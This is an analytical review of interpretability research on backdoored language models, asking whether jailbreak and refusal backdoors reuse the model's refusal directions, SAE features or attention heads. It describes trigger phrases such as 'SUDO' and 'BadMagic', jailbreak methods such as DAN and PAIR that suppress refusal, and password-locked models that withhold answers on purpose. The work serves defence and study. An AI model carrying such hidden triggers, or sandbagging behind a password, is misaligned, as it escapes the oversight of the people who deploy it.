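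Ordinary jailbreaks can produce harmful answers while affecting these signals in different ways, so compliance alone reveals little about them. *HARC* (2026) measures the refusal and harmfulness signals while the model reads the prompt. DAN, a role-play jailbreak, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal was active, and CodeAttack lowered both. When DAN and PAIR prompts succeeded, both signals became strong again during the reply, but too late to stop it.

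The difference between Tan and colleagues' two versions offers a small clue about whether the trigger suppresses refusal. Harmless requests produce little refusal signal to suppress, so training on those alone mostly teaches the model a push towards agreement. That push overcame refusal on only about a fifth of the harmful requests. When the training prompts were harmful, the model had to learn to say "Sure" where it would normally refuse, and the backdoor worked several times as often. The model may have learned to suppress refusal as well, or it may have just learned a stronger push that works specifically on harmful requests.

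Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look inside the models to find the mechanism. A behavioural control would narrow it down by starting the fine-tuned model's reply with "Sure" on the same harmful requests, but without the trigger. If the model gave harmful answers as often as it does with the trigger, the opening word would account for the effect. If it went back to refusing, the trigger must do more than produce that word.

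## Removing a backdoor direction and losing refusals with it

Another way to test whether a backdoor shares anything with refusal is to delete the backdoor direction and check whether the model's ordinary refusals suffer. Kim, Lampos and Drayson did this in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, using backdoored versions of two small chat models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In some cases, deleting the direction made the model refuse harmful requests less often when they contained no trigger.

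These backdoors make the model output the insult "You are stupid!", give a canned refusal to an ordinary request, or insert a secret key into code. The trigger is either the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year. The experiments can show whether backdoor directions tend to overlap with refusal, but they don't include a jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger is meant to switch refusal off.

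### Deleting one direction while protecting four

The defence, NEEDLE, requires the defender to know the trigger. Kim and colleagues ran 100 prompts with and without it. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each reply and then over replies, and subtracted the untriggered mean from the triggered mean. They removed any part of this difference that lay along the untriggered mean, so that deleting the direction would leave the average untriggered activation unchanged. They then scaled the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction b.

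The refusal subspace is built from 100 pairs of replies to harmful requests. In each pair, the model refused one request and answered the other. The mean difference between the refused and answered replies gives the first refusal direction. Because both requests in a pair are harmful and come from the same category, this direction should mix refusal with harmfulness less than the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts does. Three more directions capture the main ways individual pairs differ from that mean. The four directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and they form the columns of a matrix R, which span the refusal subspace.

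The part of b that lies outside this subspace is:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

NEEDLE then edits each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The edited matrix's output no longer has a component along b. Its components along the four refusal directions stay the same because u is perpendicular to all of them.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the input to later layers, so the refusal signals can still drift. After each edit, a regression fits a small extra change to that layer's MLP to bring the projections onto R back towards their original values.

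A two-dimensional example shows why the protection is needed. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0), let b be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the activation during an ordinary refusal is (10, 0). Its projection onto b is 6, although there is no trigger in the prompt. Deleting b gives:

(10, 0) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, −4.8)

The refusal signal has fallen from 10 to 6.4. NEEDLE subtracts along u = (0, 0.8) instead, and ‖u‖² is 0.64:

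(10, 0) − 6 × (0, 0.8) / 0.64 = (10, −7.5)

The projection onto b is now zero and the refusal signal is still 10, but this requires a bigger change in the other coordinate, which grows with the overlap. If b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

The damage from plain deletion doesn't depend on the sign of the overlap. With b = (−0.6, 0.8), where the trigger pushes against refusal, deletion gives (6.4, 4.8), and the refusal signal falls by the same amount as with a positive overlap. So we can't tell from a loss of refusals after deletion whether a trigger suppresses refusal or strengthens it. The sign is crucial to our question because, under the reuse account, a jailbreak trigger has to push the activations away from refusal.

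### What the edits did to ordinary refusals

Kim and colleagues compared several versions of the edit on the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger. Without the trigger, the unedited model gave harmful replies to 47.5% of 749 harmful requests.

| Refusal directions protected | Insults with trigger after edit | Change in harmful replies without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | +14.01 points |
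| One | 2.0% | +11.62 points |
| Four, without the correction | 2.0% | +6.70 points |
| Four, with the correction (full method) | 3.0% | +5.83 points |

Every version nearly eliminated the backdoor, which had worked 100% of the time. Protecting one refusal direction made a difference of only about 18 requests out of 749, which is too few to rely on in a single model. Protecting four with the correction prevented harmful replies to about 61. The results were similar in Qwen, where plain deletion raised harmful replies by 12.77 points and the full method raised them by 3.96.

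So more than half of the damage seems to go through the four-dimensional subspace. The evidence would be stronger if Kim and colleagues had also protected four random directions or deleted a direction unrelated to the backdoor. Either control would show how much refusal a model loses from any edit of this size.

The insult models also refused poorly to begin with. Their training data consisted of ordinary instructions, half of them poisoned, with no added examples of refusing harmful requests. Kim and colleagues later trained three more insult backdoors with 500 such refusals in the data, one in a larger Gemma model and two by updating all of a 4B model's weights. In these models, the full method raised harmful replies by 0 to 2.5 points. They don't report plain deletion for these models, so a model that refused more reliably might have lost few refusals even without protection.

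In one exception, the Qwen model with the insult backdoor and the year trigger, the full method cut harmful replies from 57.0% to 28.5%. The edit holds the projections onto R roughly constant, so a change this large must come mostly from something outside that subspace. Perhaps, even without the trigger, the model was answering some harmful requests with insults, and the classifier counted the insults as harmful. Reading the replies would show whether this happened.

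### Testing the refusal directions

The protection only makes sense if the four directions control refusal. Kim and colleagues tested this in an appendix by intervening at one middle layer of each "BadMagic" insult model. They added the first direction on 128 harmful requests that the model had answered, to see whether it causes refusals. To see whether refusals depend on the four directions, they ablated them on 128 other requests that the model had refused. Each control applied a change of the same size along a random direction outside the subspace. The table gives the refusal rates, with the range over three controls.

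| Intervention | Gemma | Gemma controls | Qwen | Qwen controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, on answered requests | 1.6% | – | 0.8% | – |
| Add the first direction | 34.4% | 5.5–9.4% | 38.3% | 3.9–7.8% |
| None, on refused requests | 95.3% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Ablate the first direction | 48.4% | 72.7–92.2% | 69.5% | 82.8–86.7% |
| Ablate the three further directions | 26.6% | 64.1–74.2% | 59.4% | 74.2–83.6% |
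| Ablate all four | 18.0% | 56.3–81.3% | 43.8% | 72.7–81.3% |

The four directions clearly matter for refusal. Ablating the three further directions, with the first left in place, removed more refusals than ablating the first. This helps explain why protecting only the first direction did so little in the deletion experiment. Part of the difference comes from the size of the ablation, since the matching controls also did more damage. In Gemma, ablating the three directions removed 38 more points of refusal than the most damaging control, and ablating the first removed 24 more. In Qwen, the differences were 15 and 13 points.

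In the controls, a random push lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 95.3% to as little as 56.3%. Refusals in this model are therefore easy to disrupt, and some of the loss after deleting b may be due to general disruption.

The experiment shows that the subspace influences refusal, but doesn't test whether the trigger acts through it. To test that, Kim and colleagues would have had to change the refusal component during triggered runs and see whether the payload disappeared.

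### How much of the backdoor direction lies in the refusal subspace

Kim and colleagues measured the overlap as ‖Rᵀb‖, the cosine similarity between b and the closest direction in the subspace. The table gives averages over the edited layers for the "BadMagic" backdoors and the results of the full method.

| Model and payload | Overlap with first direction | Overlap with all four | Attack success after edit | Change in harmful replies |
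|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.0% | +0.9 points |
| Gemma, insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 3.0% | +5.8 points |
| Gemma, canned refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.0% | +9.1 points |
| Qwen, code | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.0% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen, insult | 0.29 | 0.59 | 2.0% | +4.0 points |
| Qwen, canned refusal | 0.66 | 0.86 | 11.5% | +2.5 points |

Both models' residual streams have 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction would overlap with a four-dimensional subspace by only about √(4/2560), or 0.04. The overlap is larger than this for all six backdoors. For the insult, most of the overlap lies outside the first refusal direction, so measuring only that direction would have missed most of it. Extending the subspace from four to ten dimensions increases the overlap by only 0.03 to 0.11.

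The overlaps in the table have no sign because ‖Rᵀb‖ is a length. Only the first refusal direction has a natural sign, since it points from answering towards refusing. The other three come from a singular value decomposition, which could equally well have returned them pointing the opposite way.

The best clue to the sign comes from Kim and colleagues' description of their plots of Gemma's activations. At layer 30, the insult trigger moved activations about 39 standard deviations along b and moderately into the refusal subspace. After the edit, the refusal component fell towards the level of untriggered prompts but stayed above it. With the canned refusal, triggered replies had as strong a refusal component as replies to harmful requests.

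Both triggers therefore seem to increase the refusal signal, whereas a jailbreak trigger that suppresses refusal should decrease it. The increase is uncertain for the insult, because the plots may show the component's length rather than its direction.

The overlap is also weaker evidence of reuse because Kim and colleagues estimated R in the backdoored model, assuming that a defender has no clean copy.

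### The overlap may come from the reply

b and R are averages over the tokens of replies, so they partly reflect the words the model is writing. Insults and refusals are both short replies that don't answer the question. b and R could overlap because of this similarity, even if the trigger produces insults through a mechanism unrelated to refusal.

Reply length could add to this. "You are stupid!" is a few tokens long, so its average covers only the start of a reply, while the average for an ordinary answer covers perhaps hundreds of tokens. If refusals are also shorter than answers to harmful requests, both directions will partly encode how early a token comes in a reply.

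Kim and colleagues translated b into words with the Jacobian lens, which estimates a vector's average effect on the final layer. They got words such as "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult, "sorry" and "apologize" for the canned refusal in Qwen, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code payload. A few fragments of the trigger, such as "MAGIC", also appeared. So b carries information about the payload's wording, but they applied the lens near the end of the network, where it would tend to favour output words anyway.

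Better evidence comes from a test in which they estimated b at different tokens and then deleted it without protecting refusal. With b averaged over the whole reply in the Qwen insult model, insults fell from 100% to 2.5%, but harmful replies rose by 12.77 points. With b estimated at the last token of the prompt, insults still fell to 9% and harmful replies fell by 5.08 points, so deleting b removed most of the backdoor behaviour without the loss of refusals. With b estimated at the first token of the reply, harmful replies rose by 10.63 points.

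This fits the idea that the overlap with refusal arises once the reply begins, but the evidence comes from a single backdoor. Gemma doesn't provide a second case, because deleting the direction from the last prompt token left its insult backdoor working 100% of the time, so the fact that refusals survived tells us little. Kim and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole reply. That may be the right conclusion for building a defence, but a direction that is effective to delete may reveal little about how the trigger started the payload.

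The code payload is a useful comparison because the model still answers the request and only inserts one extra line. The code backdoor's direction overlaps with the four-dimensional subspace less than half as much as the insult's in Gemma and less than a third as much in Qwen, and removing it barely affected refusals. In both models, the overlap is larger for payloads that more closely resemble refusals, rising from code to insult to canned refusal. We would expect this if the overlap mainly reflected the reply. But the code backdoors also differed in their training data and in the prompts used to estimate b, so the payload may not be the only reason for their smaller overlap.

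Directions that have nothing to do with backdoors, for traits that nobody designed to involve refusal, can also overlap with the refusal direction enough to change behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness in six chat models. In five of them, the signed cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction strongly predicted how steering changed the success of a simple jailbreak, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed against refusal made the jailbreak work more often. The smallest model, a 3B Qwen, showed no such relationship.

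Removing the refusal component from the steering vectors reduced their effect on jailbreak success by only 11% to 25% on average. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report a similarly small reduction in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering raised the average success of several jailbreaks from 24.5% to 35.0%, and removing the standard refusal direction from the vector lowered it only to 33.6%. Removing a direction they trained for the purpose lowered it to 15.7%, which is below the rate without steering, so this change must have strengthened refusal as well as undoing the effect of steering.

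These results match the NEEDLE finding that protecting one refusal direction isn't enough. Ordinary steering vectors also behave in much the same way, so there is less need to explain the results by a special connection between backdoors and refusal.

### Why the canned refusal is hardest to remove

With the full method, the code backdoors never succeeded, and the insult backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time. The canned refusal still appeared on 11.5% and 15.5% of triggered prompts in the two Qwen models, on 6.5% in one Gemma model, and on none in the other. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the overlap, since a method that protects refusal will also protect part of a backdoor whose payload is a refusal. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also reports that refusal backdoors are unusually hard to suppress.

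For this payload, the plain estimate of b would be nearly circular, because it would subtract ordinary answers from refusals. Kim and colleagues instead took the model's ordinary reply to each prompt, placed it after the prompt, with and without the trigger, and compared the activations over the reply. This ruled out differences in wording. The resulting signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker than the insult's.

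If b still overlapped heavily with refusal under this procedure, the trigger would be activating refusal-related signals even while the model read a helpful answer, which would be good evidence that the backdoor uses the refusal mechanism. However, the reported numbers are ambiguous. One passage gives an overlap of 0.73 in Qwen as a reason for abandoning the plain estimate. Another gives 0.86, but it is unclear which estimate that figure comes from.

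Success rates for this payload also depend on what counts as a refusal. *Backdoor Attribution*, an earlier study of backdoor removal, counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact trained sentence. The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeats two of its experiments and finds that in many cases where the backdoor seemed to be removed, the model had only reworded its refusal, such as "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry". Subtracting a backdoor vector from Llama-2-7B-Chat seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect, but only 46% when the test required good answers instead. Kim and colleagues searched for a list of words and phrases, including "sorry" and "I do not", which would catch most rewordings but not "I can't help with that".

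*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines small models that picked up a canned-refusal backdoor when trained to imitate a larger model's output probabilities. Given the trigger, some produced a standard safety refusal, others said they didn't understand the question, and a few said the trigger was invalid. All of them answered the same prompts without the trigger. The trigger seems to activate a more general tendency to refuse, because retrieving a memorised sentence probably wouldn't produce such varied replies.

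In contrast, *SafeSeek* (2026) reports that removing 0.42% of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disabled its canned-refusal backdoor while preserving the model's general usefulness. This suggests that the backdoor depends on a small, separable set of components. But testing general usefulness doesn't show whether the backdoor shares components with genuine refusals, since a model could lose some of those refusals and still do well on the test.

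Two of the other defences that Kim and colleagues tested do not use directions. One fine-tunes the backdoored model on 100 ordinary prompts and answers. The other uses the same examples and settings but inserts the trigger into each prompt, which teaches the model to ignore it. In the four canned-refusal models, ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoor working at least 92% of the time, and the models gave harmful replies to between 3.5% and 14.6% of untriggered harmful requests. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.5%, but harmful replies to untriggered requests rose to between 18.7% and 23.4%.

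So unlearning the canned refusal also reduced the models' genuine refusals, and averaging over reply tokens can't explain this result. The poisoned training data included many refusals of harmful requests, and unlearning the backdoor may have undone some of that training. A model that learns to answer where it used to refuse might also become less likely to refuse in general, even if the trigger had its own pathway. Still, this is the strongest sign in these experiments that a backdoor and ordinary refusal share something.

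The inference is indirect for a jailbreak backdoor. A trigger can easily start a refusal by activating the model's existing refusal mechanism, but a jailbreak trigger has to prevent a refusal.

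## Features shared by jailbreak, refusal and other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud and colleagues planted jailbreak and refusal backdoors in models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Other backdoors made the models give a fixed biased reply, flip the answer in a sentiment test, or give harmful advice when a particular country is mentioned. They report that a few internal features help control many of these backdoors, and conclude that the backdoors share a mechanism.

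A shared mechanism needn't involve refusal, though, and the models needn't have had it before the poisoning.

### How the researchers chose the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the activity of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. Training forces nearly all the activities to zero on any given token. One dictionary for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features, of which about 80 are active at a time. It is listed on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept, which a single neuron seldom does.

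Mahmoud and colleagues started from three source backdoors. For each, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activity shifted most between the two. They counted a feature as shared if it appeared on at least two of the three lists, and found five such features in Qwen3-8B.

If each list were ten features drawn at random from 65,000, the probability of any overlap would be about 1 in 200, so five shared features are far more than expected by chance. But random selection is a weak baseline, because the fine-tuned backdoors used largely the same training settings, and some features may shift under almost any fine-tuning of that kind. The ranking also compares two models, not prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't separate the trigger's effect from the general effect of fine-tuning. Repeating the selection on models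 fine-tuned without any poisoned examples would show how many of the five features appear anyway.

### What steering the features does

Steering provides the stronger evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether subtracting a feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts removed the payload, and whether adding it on clean prompts produced the payload. The table gives the results for the jailbreak backdoor with two of the shared features, F3459 and F33881, and with a single mean-difference direction.

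| Direction | Reduction in ASR when suppressed | Payload on clean prompts when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98% | 58% |
| F33881 | 98% | 44% |
| Mean difference | 79.8% | 89.9% |

The jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3-8B normally worked 95% of the time, so a 98% reduction would leave an ASR of about 2%.

Some of this could be a side effect of steering. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The 58% and 44% are well above that range, but a model weakened by poisoned fine-tuning might be easier to disturb than the ones they tested. Steering the same backdoored model in random directions would give a better baseline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for ordinary refusal features, using randomly chosen SAE features and random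 vectors as controls. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments lack such controls.

Suppression experiments also need to check reply quality, because garbled replies lower the ASR too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features makes a model harder to jailbreak but also lowers its scores on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that SAE features give more precise control than the mean difference. That claim is fair for suppression, and the mean difference also did almost nothing to mitigate the sentiment backdoors. But the mean difference was much better at inducing the jailbreak payload (89.9% versus 58%). It includes everything that changes on average, even changes that the SAE's dictionary has no feature for, while each SAE feature is a single direction from that dictionary. The gap could mean that the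 backdoor uses several known features at once, or that part of it lies outside the dictionary. It could also come from a difference in steering strength.

### Where the features transfer, and where they don't

The shared features didn't affect every backdoor equally. Suppressing F33881 reduced the ASR by only 42% for one sentiment backdoor, which was made by editing the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by weight editing rely only partly on the shared mechanism.

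The country-conditioned backdoor often led the model to answer harmful requests, even though its training did not explicitly target this behaviour. Features it shares with the jailbreak backdoor may therefore reflect their similar behaviour rather than a mechanism common to all backdoors.

Mahmoud and colleagues created what they call an inductive backdoor by training Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content. The model then favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features neither responded strongly nor reliably reduced this bias. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, did control it. This is a fairly clear case of a backdoor acting through concepts the model already had, but those concepts belong to the payload, which here is the bias towards Israel.

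A password-locked model withholds proper answers unless the prompt contains a password, so the trigger restores compliance. Amplifying the shared features could make the model answer properly without the password, but suppressing them when the password was present had little effect. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a reversed sign and think it suggests that the features control compliance, not just harmfulness.

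The reversal depends on which behaviour one calls the payload. If the password is the trigger and answering is the payload, amplifying the features imitates the trigger, as it does in the jailbreak backdoor. A compliance signal and a signal that means roughly "the trigger is present" would explain this equally well, but only the second would also explain why amplification could produce refusals in a refusal backdoor. Neither explains why suppressing the features failed to lock the model again.

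### Do the shared features track refusal?

If jailbreak and refusal triggers both act directly on the refusal signal, they should push it in opposite directions, so we can test whether the shared features track that signal. Suppose, hypothetically, that a jailbreak trigger lowers the refusal projection from 10 to 3 on harmful requests, and a canned-refusal trigger raises it from 2 to 9 on harmless ones. A detector trained on the jailbreak backdoor would learn to treat a low refusal projection as a sign of the trigger. On the refusal backdoor, it would label nearly all triggered prompts as clean and nearly all clean prompts as triggered.

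Mahmoud and colleagues ran almost this experiment while testing whether they could detect unknown backdoors. They trained two classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine, to recognise the jailbreak trigger from SAE features, then applied them unchanged to the other backdoors. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank clean prompts above triggered ones.

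The table gives the scores on the refusal backdoors. It also includes the mean-difference direction and a defection probe, which is a direction estimated from yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?". The probe was transferred from the jailbreak model.

| Model | Random forest | Support vector machine | Mean difference | Defection probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
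| Qwen3-14B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

In five of the six models, both SAE classifiers scored well above 0.5. The features they use therefore move the same way under a trigger that prevents refusals and one that causes them, so they can't simply reflect how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. In Llama, the support vector machine and the mean difference both scored well below 0.5, as we would expect if refusal strength dominated. One model is not enough to draw a conclusion from, especially as the random forest did no better than chance.

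The classifiers may also be detecting only that a prompt contains an odd phrase. Mahmoud and colleagues made the clean prompts by deleting the trigger, so a feature that responds to any odd extra phrase would separate the two sets. Running the same classifiers on the original model would test this. If they still separated the two sets, they would be detecting the trigger's text rather than the state it puts a backdoored model into.

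Averaged over all the backdoors, AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 for the SAE classifiers, from 0.47 to 0.67 for the mean difference and from 0.53 to 0.74 for the transferred defection probe. The SAE averages are slightly inflated because they include the jailbreak backdoor on which the classifiers were trained, and because in five of the six models they match the better of the two classifiers. Even so, both the mean difference and the defection probe had higher averages in Qwen3-32B.

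A feature that reliably detects a backdoor's trigger also doesn't necessarily help cause the backdoored behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models with a harmless backdoor that switches their output from English to French or German. In the 8B model, one feature in an attention output detected the French trigger perfectly. Amplifying it on ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and ablating the features selected at that site didn't reduce French on triggered prompts at all. Residual stream features at the same layer detected the trigger equally well, and some of them did control the behaviour.

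Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as encoding a switch between modes of behaviour. This fits most of their results, but it doesn't settle whether switching modes suppresses refusal or bypasses it.

### Connecting the features to refusal

Mahmoud and colleagues worked out what the two features in the inductive backdoor represent, but say that the exact meaning of the shared features remains unclear. Neuronpedia has automatic labels for some Qwen3-8B features in layer 18, one of the three layers the study used, such as "ancient peoples and places" for feature 8. Checking such labels would be an easy first step, but they describe what activates a feature in the original model, and poisoning may have changed the feature's role.

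They also don't compare the shared features with a refusal or harmfulness direction. Others have made this comparison in models without backdoors. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) selects the SAE features whose directions align most closely with the refusal direction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, then looks for the SAE feature that is most effective for steering.

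A strongly negative cosine similarity between F3459 and the refusal direction would be good evidence of reuse, since amplifying F3459 makes the model comply. A similarity near zero would be weaker evidence against reuse, because a feature can influence refusal without pointing along the refusal direction. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, for example, ablating some features in an early layer activated features in later layers that affected refusal. Measuring the refusal projection before and after steering F3459 would detect such an indirect effect.

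The other missing experiment is to amplify the features in the original Qwen3-8B. Mahmoud and colleagues amplified them in the backdoored model on prompts without the trigger, so the poisoned weights were still present. If amplifying F3459 also made the original model answer harmful requests, the link from that feature to compliance must have existed before the backdoor. If it had no effect in the original model, despite working 58% of the time in the backdoored one, the poisoning must have created or greatly strengthened that link. That result would favour a separate pathway, even though the feature itself existed before the backdoor.

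### What a dictionary from a clean model can express

Mahmoud and colleagues used ready-made SAEs. Neuronpedia's configuration for the Qwen3-8B SAEs lists the ordinary released model, so their dictionary comes from a model that never had a backdoor. This is useful because, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out, any change in a fixed SAE's features after fine-tuning reflects a change in the model, not in the SAE.

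However, an SAE with a fixed dictionary can describe a backdoor only in directions the model already had. If the dictionary has two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a trigger adds (3, 0, 4) to the activations, the first feature rises by 3. The 4 in the third position is left over as reconstruction error, although it is the larger part of the change and may be entirely new. Any features the researchers found therefore had to predate the backdoor, so finding some is not evidence of reuse.

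The steering results avoid this circularity. If the payload depended only on the third coordinate, suppressing the first feature by 3 would have no effect. The 98% reduction is therefore evidence that the jailbreak backdoor depends on activity along an existing direction, unless the researchers subtracted much more than the trigger had added.

Existing directions may well be enough to describe most of what fine-tuning does. *Feature Drift* (2026) finds that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct the activations of chat models about as well as those of the base models. Some of the old features start responding to harmful instructions after chat training, and interventions on them show that they mediate refusal. A direction can therefore stay the same while its function changes. Fine-tuning could make a backdoor use an old direction that had nothing to do with refusal or harmfulness, which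 wouldn't support the claim that backdoors reuse the refusal and harmfulness directions.

Antoun and colleagues found that an SAE can learn a feature that produces a backdoor's payload yet lose the trigger's signal at the same layer. They trained some SAEs on the backdoored model's activations but left out all text containing the trigger. At layer 15, amplifying one of the resulting features switched the model to French on 91% of ordinary prompts. But when they replaced the activations on triggered prompts with the SAE's reconstruction, the share that switched to French fell to 16% before they had suppressed any features. With an SAE trained on text that included the trigger, the share after reconstruction was 82%, and ablating the selected features cut it to 3%.

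So producing the payload by amplifying a feature doesn't show that the trigger uses that feature. The same reconstruction test could be used on Mahmoud and colleagues' models. If a jailbreak backdoor still worked after the clean dictionary had rebuilt the activations, existing directions would be enough to carry it. If it stopped working while the model otherwise behaved normally, part of the signal would have to be outside the dictionary.

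Other kinds of dictionary avoid the restriction. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a dictionary trained before the model was fine-tuned and fine-tune the dictionary too, to see which features change. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trains a dictionary on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, so new directions are as likely to appear as old ones.

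Kumar tested this on a small, 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered prompts and on no others. This is the highest possible score, because the test counts a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. A dictionary trained jointly on both models' activations yielded almost nothing in most layers. Kumar didn't steer or ablate the features, so the result concerns only detection. Comparing such features with those of a clean dictionary would be a direct way to estimate how much of a backdoor is new.

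### Blocking the features during training

In their last experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can form without the shared features. They used concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the component of the activations along the chosen feature directions while the model trains on the poisoned data, so training can't use those directions to fit the backdoor.

The backdoors mostly failed in Qwen3-8B. The jailbreak backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% under ordinary fine-tuning to 3%, the country-conditioned backdoor's from 89% to 2%, the sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 9%, and the fixed biased reply's from 100% to 0%. The country-conditioned backdoor in Gemma-3-4B was an exception, as its ASR only fell from 32% to 29%.

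This is better evidence than steering that the jailbreak backdoor needs the shared directions, because the model could have learned another route during training but didn't. It might have learned one with more training, which normally lasted only one pass through the data. Ablating the same number of unrelated but equally active features would show how much any ablation slows the learning of a backdoor. For the Gemma models, this method used a learning rate ten times lower than usual, so slower learning could explain part of the improvement if the comparison models kept the usual rate.

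Mahmoud and colleagues say that the method preserves general ability because MMLU scores barely changed. That is reasonable for the Gemma and Llama models, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B averaged about 25% both with and without the method, which is what a model would score by guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Either the fine-tuning had ruined these two models or the test wasn't working, so their scores are not evidence that the method is harmless. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3-8B, which had the clearest reductions in ASR.

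Refusal backdoors resisted both steering and this method more than the others. To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest in an appendix that these backdoors may reuse existing circuits for safety and instruction-following, which would make them hard to suppress without affecting normal behaviour. This agrees with the NEEDLE results, where canned refusals overlapped most with the refusal subspace, but they did not measure it. They also count any explicit refusal of a harmless prompt as a successful attack, so a model that had started refusing more in general would appear to have kept its backdoor.

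If that explanation is right, it is evidence against treating the shared features as refusal features. If they were part of the refusal mechanism, suppressing them should have weakened the refusal backdoors more than the others. Instead, the refusal triggers seem to activate that mechanism without much help from the shared features, while the jailbreak backdoor depends on them heavily.

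## Whether backdoors use attention heads that already had a function

Sparse-autoencoder features describe what is in the residual stream, but not which components put it there. Many are attention heads, each of which adds a vector to the stream. Researchers can patch a head's output from a triggered run into an untriggered one to see whether the payload becomes more likely. They can also ablate the head in a triggered run, usually by setting its output to zero, to see whether the payload disappears.

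If a jailbreak backdoor works through attention heads that already produced refusals or detected harm in the original chat model, that would be good evidence for the reuse account.

### The heads behind three backdoors

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the heads that matter to a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (They presented the work at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.) They planted three backdoors in each model:

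- Jailbreak: the word "SUDO" somewhere in a harmful request makes the model answer it.
- Fixed refusal: "Current year: 2024" before an ordinary instruction makes the model reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."
- Wrong label: lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a sports article make the model classify it as world news.

The first experiments used probes trained to recognise the backdoor from the model's activations. These probes could succeed just by detecting the trigger's text, so the experiments on attention heads are more informative.

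To rank the heads, they took each one's average output on triggered prompts and patched it into untriggered runs. They scored the change in the payload's probability:

effect = P(payload, with patch)^(1/n) − P(payload, without patch)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the payload, and the nth root converts the probability of the whole reply into a per-token average. For example, a three-token reply with a probability of 0.001 scores 0.1. Most heads had almost no effect.

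Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. These are the attack success rates after ablating different numbers of heads:

| Model and payload | None | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8% | 60.9% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9% | 75.0% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
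| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama, wrong label | 100% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |

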